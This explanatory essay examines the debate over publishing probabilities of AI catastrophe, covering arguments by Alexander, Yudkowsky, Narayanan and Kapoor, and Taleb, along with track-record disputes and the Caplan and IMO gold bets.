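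Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. The two are equivalent for a single toss, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence, because a test toss changes the odds for the next one only if the coin is biased. A government facing a poorly understood risk may want to pay for more evidence before acting, and it can't tell from "5%" whether that would help. Forecasters can fix this by saying more about the number, such as how far it would move if certain things happened.

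### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish between things about the future that are easy to predict and things that aren't. Their *Resources for Introduction* covers this distinction under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". One of their examples is a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but anyone can predict that the buyer won't win. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, lists this example among the book's best passages. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result of building superintelligent AI is likewise an easy call and its date a hard one.

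Their position is nearly the opposite of Hassabis's, since he gives odds on a date but not on doom. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky says that people have often thought an invention was fifty years away when it was two, and the reverse, so they need plans that work with two years' warning or less. The blog Cold Takes is milder. It found that the predictions of a few famous science-fiction writers were not great, but not bad enough to give up on predicting the future.

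Cotra's forecast supports both sides. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that current opinion runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s. By that account, Yudkowsky was right to distrust the date. But Alexander also found that most of the assumptions critics had challenged held up better than the critics' own. He could separate the sound parts from the faulty one because Cotra had published her numbers and working, which a forecast of "well before 2050" does not provide.

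The lottery example is a poor argument for withholding a probability of the outcome. Predicting that a ticket will lose is an easy call because the odds against it are millions to one and anyone can work them out. Calling an outcome easy means giving it a probability close to 100%, so someone who says it has already formed a probability and more or less stated it. The distinction between easy and hard calls justifies withholding only a probability for the date.

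*Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, explains when a prediction is easy: "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable." But pathways aren't equally likely, so counting them isn't enough. If nine out of ten pathways end in ruin but the tenth has a 60% chance of happening, the chance of ruin is only 40%. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard it is to make AI share human aims, whether an AI without them could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. If each has a 70% chance of going the way the book expects, given the ones before it, the chance of ruin is 34%. A reader who puts the chance at 95% and one who puts it at 34% could both call the danger grave, and they would need to give their numbers to see how much they disagree.

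### Probabilities as a guide to policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the danger is much smaller than Yudkowsky does, and they distrust the numbers for different reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to justify it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that.

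A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers of the same age in the same city. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which cases they choose, but that is accurate enough for their business. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

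A forecaster can also argue from a theory. Astronomers estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from the relation between the size of asteroids and how often they hit the Earth, which they know from thousands of small impacts. There is no such theory for AI. Attempts to build one, like Cotra's, assume that an AI would need about as much computing power as a brain, and they don't address whether people could control it.

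That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the published graph. These estimates differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record, however good, can reveal whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other will have the better log score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score.

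These figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Detecting gross exaggeration takes even fewer. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events, when the true chance of each is one in a million, expects about five to happen, and by her own figures the chance that none does is less than 1%. Organisers could therefore measure skill on rare events by collecting hundreds of them. But they couldn't show that skill in forecasting dam failures or volcanic eruptions carries over to AI, so the lack of comparable cases is the stronger objection.

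Narayanan and Kapoor add that the log score's harsh penalties push an unsure forecaster towards the top of her range. They specify in a footnote that she does best to report the mean of her range. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the mean is 3.4%, far above the middle value. But 3.4% is also the probability of the event given her beliefs, so the score doesn't lead her to exaggerate.

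Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using P(doom) estimates to inform policy. They want each forecast to come with an explanation but don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They also say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) was therefore wrong to dismiss their essay as a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

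Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and so had an interest in the matter, gave a better reply, which was that governments already face risks without good precedents, such as nuclear escalation. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021. Its forecast reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headed "No, Russia will not invade Ukraine", and Russia invaded on 24 February. So a crowd can do well on an event many people thought unthinkable, although wars between neighbours have far more precedents than extinction does.

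Hickman also argued that numbers make disagreements about AI clearer, but the numbers in the example given are inconsistent. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, she would raise her estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. Her current estimate should therefore be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk she stated. She would not have found this contradiction if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay lists exposing such contradictions among the benefits of using numbers.

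Narayanan and Kapoor rely on unstated probabilities too. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. A policy that costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth is worth its cost if that chance is above 1%. An official who rejects the policy as too expensive is treating the chance as lower than that, even if she never says so.

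They propose choosing policies that help across the whole range of estimates. This works for cheap precautions, such as better accident reporting. It doesn't settle whether to restrict AI development, because the right choice there depends on the size of the risk.

### The size of the stakes

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, objects to yes-or-no questions because they cover only whether something happens, while the harm depends on how much of it happens. He and Tetlock explained this difference in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), and Taleb later used it to attack forecasting tournaments.

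Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If they passed that threshold, the first would kill about 2 million people and the second about 200 million. A forecaster who says 1% for both is right and earns the same score on each, even though the second disease's expected death toll is a hundred times higher.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem when extreme events are common enough. In many models of wars and epidemics, the chance that the toll exceeds x falls in proportion to x^−α. If α is above 1, the average toll among events that pass a threshold K is K × α/(α − 1). This is twice the threshold when α is 2 and 11 times the threshold when α is 1.1, however high the threshold is. A perfect record of forecasting whether tolls pass K doesn't distinguish the two cases. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2022), in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed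 variables*, conclude that people facing such risks should protect themselves against ruin rather than rely on forecasts.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered in *False dichotomy alert* that the tournaments were never presented as measuring the tails. The tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgement, which required questions that would resolve soon. Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid missing any disaster, and Tetlock and his colleagues asked how he could justify that trade-off without some judgement of how likely the disasters are. They also conceded that nobody knows how much their methods improve forecasts of rare and extreme events.

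Taleb's argument is good against anyone who treats a high score on short-run questions as protection from catastrophe. It is a weak reason for not publishing probabilities, because a forecaster can give them for several thresholds, such as one million, ten million and a hundred million deaths, which will distinguish the second disease from the first. The argument is also weaker against forecasts of extinction than against most others, because the question fixes the size of the loss.

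### Reputation, deference and lost conditions

Some reasons for not publishing probabilities are more likely to influence people than to be stated in an essay. A famous expert already trusted by the public has little to gain from a good score and could lose her reputation with a bad one. An unknown forecaster has little reputation to lose and could build one by scoring well. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues, so some famous experts have good reason to worry about being scored. Jotto999 thought that scoring would probably make Yudkowsky look much less prescient, and considered that a point in favour of scoring.

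If readers took silence as a sign that an expert expected a poor score, the best experts would publish to set themselves apart. The next best would then have to follow, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't happen in the AI debate because readers don't punish silence and some people are silent for other reasons. Experts can also publish probabilities without committing to a view. A speaker on a 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast observed that someone who gives everything a 50% chance will never be terribly wrong or terribly right.

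A more public-spirited worry is that other people will defer to a published number. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky says that long lists of caveats and alternative calculations probably make readers trust a report more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect later forecasters to start from the medians of the 2022 tournament and adjust them slightly, so estimates could converge without any new evidence. Readers could then mistake copied estimates for independent opinions.

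Alexander defends some deference to experts. He compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% probability of a global catastrophe to citing climatologists on global warming, since both point to the arguments that convinced an expert. The comparison holds only if AI researchers know as much about catastrophe as climatologists know about the climate, which the sceptics deny. Hiding the crowd's forecast at first, as Metaculus does, is a simpler remedy for copying.

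People also drop the conditions on a probability when they repeat it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI will spread through society less than three years after it arrives. A headline could easily make that sound like three years from today.

The conditions matter even more for the risk of extinction, because that risk depends on what people do about it. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 50% chance if companies take no precautions and a 5% chance if they do, and thinks it 80% likely that they will. Her overall figure is 14%. An official deciding whether to require precautions needs the 50% and the 5%, and can't recover them from the 14%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a deeper problem, which is that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning for asteroids but not for AI. Companies make AI controllable partly to sell it, so nobody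 can say what a world without precautions would look like.

A probability can mislead even when all its conditions are stated. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor commented that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. They disagreed with her about whether 15% was a small risk, even though everyone knew what she meant by the number.

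### Keeping a record without publishing it

Forecasters who worry about frightening the public or swaying other forecasters can record their probabilities privately. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, recommends recording forecasts because AI changes so fast that people forget what they thought impossible a few years earlier. A private record is enough for that purpose and can be scored like any other, although outsiders cannot check it.

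A forecaster who doesn't publish her probabilities can still let readers check them later by sealing them. She saves the probabilities in a file with some random text and publishes the file's hash, a short code that can't be turned back into the file. When the question resolves, she releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that she hasn't altered it. She has to announce in advance how many files she has sealed, or she could seal ten contradictory forecasts and open only the most accurate one.

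Sealing a probability doesn't help someone who believes, as Yudkowsky does, that working out a number would damage his judgement. Another person could instead offer him choices between gambles, work out the probabilities his answers imply, and seal them without telling him what they are.

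## Claiming foresight without a scored record

Some people who decline to publish probabilities still take credit for foreseeing events. Jotto999 wrote the May 2022 essay on forecasting track records to object to this. The essay opens with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can say when, and reminds everyone of the warning whenever the market falls.

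In the essay, Jotto999 lists four conditions that forecasts must meet before they earn anyone a reputation for foresight:

- The forecaster recorded them in advance. Otherwise a vague worry can turn into a prediction once the event has happened.
- They are clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened. "Trouble in the markets" could mean a recession, a bank failure or a bad week for shares.
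- They include probabilities, which rules out "may" and lets others check the forecaster's calibration.
- There are enough of them to rule out a fluke or a selection of the successes.

The pundit's warnings are public, so they may meet the first condition, but they fail the other three. They would also score badly if he attached probabilities to them. Suppose a recession begins in 15% of years and the pundit gives it an 80% chance every year. He would warn of every recession, but his average Brier score would be 0.55, compared with 0.13 for someone who says 15% every year.

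The essay appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where commenters offered examples of Eliezer Yudkowsky's foresight. One recalled him saying at a party in 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards general AI. The commenter had never written the remark down before, and "real progress" has no agreed test. Another noted that Yudkowsky bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. The purchase was a clear, dated decision, but it is a single example and doesn't show how likely he thought a recovery was.

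### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky had told Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, that, judging by later events, he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". "FOOM" means a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities. In that 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a small team's AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson, an economist, expected slower change spread across many organisations.

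Several commenters under Jotto999's essay compared the debate with later events. Zack Davis noted that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing, so that prediction seems clearly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo added that Hanson had expected software copies of human brains to arrive before general AI, which now looked unlikely.

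Christiano also thought poorly of Hanson's estimate that human-level AI was about 300 years away. Hanson had based it on researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come towards human ability, including one researcher's report of 5% progress in 20 years on reasoning by analogy. Christiano gave a language model ten puzzles of the kind that researcher used, and it got nine right.

However, Christiano thought events had gone against Yudkowsky on the debate's central subject. AI projects had come to cost billions of dollars, and he thought a takeover by a team of nine people looked even less likely than in 2008. A commenter, habryka, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 staff when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as evidence against the argument for small teams.

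Christiano and Kokotajlo both judged that Yudkowsky's views had held up better overall, but someone who cares most about whether a small team could take over the world could reasonably prefer Hanson's. The record of the debate dates from 2008, so it meets the timing condition, but Yudkowsky and Hanson had no agreed way to weigh their many claims against each other. Davis warned that people can explain afterwards why events surprised their side less, almost as easily as they argued for that side in the first place. The exchange about team sizes went better because habryka had made a claim specific enough for Davis to check by counting names.

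### Ahead of Metaculus

In April 2022, Yudkowsky implied, in a remark about people who update in predictable directions, that he had been ahead of the Metaculus crowd. This claim has better support than the one about Hanson. Yudkowsky had already hinted in his 2021 dialogue at a median for general AI well before 2050, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague who defended him in the comments, pointed out that the Metaculus date later moved from 2052 to 2035.

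Yudkowsky's statement was on record in advance, and a median before 2050 means a probability above 50% that the event happens before then. But it is a single forecast and gives no distribution to score. The event hasn't happened yet, so the only support so far is that other forecasters changed their minds. Bensinger called it a reason for a small change of opinion.

In the comments, Yudkowsky called his April post a "successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", because the crowd's date moved again in May. Eli Tyre replied that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking what Metaculus would forecast later, and most people would have forgotten the post. A remark that people count only when it comes true is weak evidence of its author's accuracy, because being wrong wouldn't harm his reputation.

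Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied" in the essay. Kokotajlo thought his own forecasts of general AI were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but admitted he had little record to prove it. He thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

### Knowledge that comes from models and arguments

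Bensinger thought that Jotto999 had mistaken an ordinary claim for a boast. Yudkowsky had said that Metaculus was wrong on one very hard question, not that he could beat it in general. A physicist can think a crowd is wrong about a physics question without ranking highly on Metaculus, because the rank is an imperfect measure of how much physics someone knows.

Bensinger also argued that people learn most of what they know by asking which explanation best fits facts they already have. Written predictions guard against hindsight and dishonesty, but someone who trusted nothing else would have to ignore a lifetime of experience. He quoted Elizabeth van Nostrand's example of an investor who correctly believes that a share is overpriced but can hardly make money from it because she doesn't know when the price will fall. The recession pundit may likewise understand the economy's weaknesses without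 knowing when the next crisis will come.

An investor with this skill could still demonstrate it over a few hundred shares, because more of the shares she called overpriced would fall within a year than market prices implied. The arrival of general AI is a single event, so nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting it this way, and the defence is stronger there than for shares.

Bensinger added that Yudkowsky expects AI to advance in jumps that are hard to foresee. On that view, success at predicting the next benchmark score is weak evidence that someone can predict general AI. But Bensinger also described how scoring forecasts could test this belief that AI is unpredictable. Someone could choose 50 tasks and collect forecasts of how well AI will do them over the next five years. If Yudkowsky is right, most people will forecast badly and the results will jump more than Christiano expects.

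Jotto999 answered that anyone who thinks Metaculus is wrong about a question can enter a different distribution, as wide as they like, and that doing so a few times would start a track record. Entering the forecasts wouldn't take long, though questions about general AI might not be scored for decades.

Bensinger is right that someone can disagree with one estimate without having a place on a leaderboard. Christiano's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky had repeatedly presented himself as better at prediction than other people, and had treated this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. A claim about general predictive ability needs evidence from more than one question.

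David Manheim later reviewed the essay for LessWrong's retrospective on the posts of 2022. He agreed with its main point and said that people's confidence in predictions, even on LessWrong, is almost never based on calibration data. But he thought Jotto999 had focused far too much on Yudkowsky, since relatively few people in the community had substantial forecasting records. The four conditions apply equally to experts who say that AI is harmless, most of whom would also fail to meet them.

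### Garfinkel's list of failed predictions

A month after the essay, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that people should be wary of relying on Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI. Yudkowsky had said that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel wanted readers to know how some of Yudkowsky's earlier dramatic predictions had turned out.

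Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that powerful nanotechnology would probably emerge suddenly, "no later than 2010", and would lead to human extinction by default. Garfinkel understood this belief to be a large part of the reason for founding the institute where Yudkowsky worked. About two years later, Yudkowsky thought his team had a substantial chance of building general AI before 2010. These predictions had dates and were clearly wrong, so they meet the timing and clarity conditions better than the debate with Hanson does.

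Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked". A reader of the LessWrong copy, *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, asked why he would publish a list he knew to be misleading. Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists and picked the examples that first came to mind. He had wanted to call them the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised he couldn't show that they were representative. He regretted not saying in the post how he had chosen the examples.

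A selected list of failures has the same weakness as a selected list of successes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person makes 100 predictions and gives each a 95% chance. About five will fail, and a critic can publish those five without mentioning the other 95. Five failures would be stronger evidence of poor calibration if the person had made only six such predictions, but the list doesn't show how many they made.

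Other readers objected to holding Yudkowsky responsible for what he wrote so young. His website tells people to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and one reader compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few young people start an organisation and spend years acting on the belief that a new technology will soon kill everyone. He also thought the prediction closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making about AI. Garfinkel's answer is a convincing case that the prediction matters, but it doesn't show how often Yudkowsky made such mistakes after 2001.

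One AI researcher replied that a mixed record comes with working on ideas that nobody else has explored. On this view, people should listen to Yudkowsky for the arguments he discovered but correct for his overconfidence when they use his numbers. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but thought this was little evidence of whether his probabilities were reliable.

Some decisions depend heavily on the forecast probability. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone regardless of what a funder does, preventing a deadly pandemic loses half its long-run value, because there is a 50% chance that the people it saves will die anyway. If the chance is 99.99%, preventing the pandemic keeps only one ten-thousandth of its long-run value.

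Bensinger accused Jotto999 of a double standard for sharing Garfinkel's post after refusing to count Yudkowsky's unscored successes. Jotto999 replied that the post wasn't a forecasting record either, but that people must be able to question pundits whom nobody can formally score. This reply is reasonable as long as unscored successes also count as weak evidence.

### A bet on the end of the world

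A bet meets most of the four conditions because two people have to agree on terms, a date and odds before the event. Jotto999 praised Yudkowsky for making two bets.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who had won every public bet he had made, thought the fear of extinction by AI was fanciful. Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky that January. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. He would also win if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world.

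Because nobody can collect after an extinction, the bet pays the pessimist first, which also makes it a loan. Caplan's money doubles in about 13 years, a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. He described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that.

The probability implied by the bet therefore depends on the interest rate. Let r be the annual real rate, T the number of years and p the chance that the world ends in the way the bet describes. Leaving aside attitudes to risk and the chance of default, Yudkowsky gains on average if

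p > 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ/2.

With no interest, the threshold is 50%, which is why people describe the bet as even odds. At a real interest rate of 2% it is about 35%, and at 5.5% it is zero. Caplan expects to gain if he thinks the chance is below the same threshold, so his taking the bet shows little about whether he would put the chance at 20% or one in a million.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet shows even less. In a comment under the announcement, he said that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one that the AI system AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan had kept winning, so Yudkowsky jokingly proposed using Caplan's luck to save the world.

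The bet remains open, and Caplan (2026) reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn accepted it. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Caplan's money now doubles in less than four years if he wins. At a 2% real interest rate, Colbourn can therefore expect to gain only if he puts the chance of doom at about 46% or more.

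Caplan added that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. This is some evidence about how firmly people hold the belief, but lenders limit what anyone can borrow, and someone who sees a 30% chance of doom still expects to repay the debt.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to bet on their larger disagreement, whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly, but they couldn't find a good question about it. Christiano was willing to bet that the world economy would double within four years before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

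Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students, as the subject of their bet. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under conditions such as the human time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The published stake was credit for good judgement, not money.

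In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. One reader doubted at first that OpenAI's announcement met the terms. Under a statement already posted on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, the bet would be settled by a credible public announcement. The market resolved Yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

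According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the medals provided little information about progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models could have missed gold. Christiano had foreseen that a lucky set of easier problems might be enough for a medal, which is why he gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years.

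### How much one result can show

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. A reader who had thought them equally likely to be the better forecaster would now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit.

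Even a factor of two is too much for judging who understands AI better. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* suggested about 1.05, because neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that a bet between two people who had each thought about it for a few hours was an imperfect test of their broader views.

The gold result is weaker evidence about who understands AI better than about who gave the better estimate. Suppose the person who understands AI better has a 60% chance of giving the better of two quick estimates. The probability of gold is then 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 8% = 12.8% if Yudkowsky understands AI better, and 11.2% if Christiano does. Gold is therefore 1.14 times as likely if Yudkowsky understands AI better, which raises an even chance that he does to only 53%.

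More bets would help, but slowly. If 16% were always the right probability and the rival always said 8%, a forecaster who said 16% would gain one bit on 16% of questions and lose 0.13 bits on the rest, an average gain of about 0.05 bits per question. Reaching odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, takes 4.25 bits, which would require about 85 independent questions on average.

A single result can change beliefs about AI more than beliefs about the bettors. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Readers can hold him to those figures, although Epoch AI's account of the easy problems gives him a reason to change his estimates by less.

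### What bets show and scores don't

A bet compares two forecasters but doesn't show how accurate either was. Yudkowsky won, but his forecast has a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, where lower is better. Someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25. Christiano's forecast was close to the 8.6% that AI experts gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Soon after the Manifold market opened, a trader reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%, but even 40% would have scored 0.36, far better than either man.

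A bet made without stated probabilities shows only whether each person's probability is above or below a threshold. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a much larger wager, agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. Leaving aside interest and attitudes to risk, the first group gains on average if the chance is above 20%, and the second if it is below. MacAskill could put the chance at 25% or 90% and take the same side, whereas a proper scoring rule would give him a reason to state his actual probability.

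A run of winning bets can also mislead, because a bettor chooses both the question and the opponent. One reader of Caplan's announcement said he could bet ten economists that the dollar would avoid hyperinflation and win every time without showing any skill. Another thought Caplan's real talent was for finding people willing to make bad bets. Lost bets can mislead too. Yudkowsky said he had been on the same side as the Good Judgment superforecasters in both of his 2016 losses, so those losses do little to show that he was worse than good forecasters.

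Bets have an advantage over forecasting platforms because opponents have to look for a question on which their views differ. Two people can earn similar scores on hundreds of Metaculus questions without testing what they disagree about. Christiano and Yudkowsky's long search for a question showed that their disagreement about the future had few consequences they could check soon. Bets also make careless claims expensive, at least when the stakes are larger than $100.

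### Records since 2022

In 2022, Kokotajlo admitted to having little track record. He has since published dated figures in the *AI 2027* scenario. These figures meet the conditions about timing and clarity but do not include probabilities.

In May 2022 a commenter on Jotto999's essay found that the Metaculus page for Yudkowsky's public predictions had no resolved entries. A public registry of bets listed two that he had lost and none that he had won. He had staked 1 against 20 on one of them, so losing it doesn't show that he misjudged the odds. The Olympiad result has since added to his record a forecast with a number, a deadline and an agreed outcome. His bet with Caplan can add only a loss, because he would win it only if no one were left alive to record the result.
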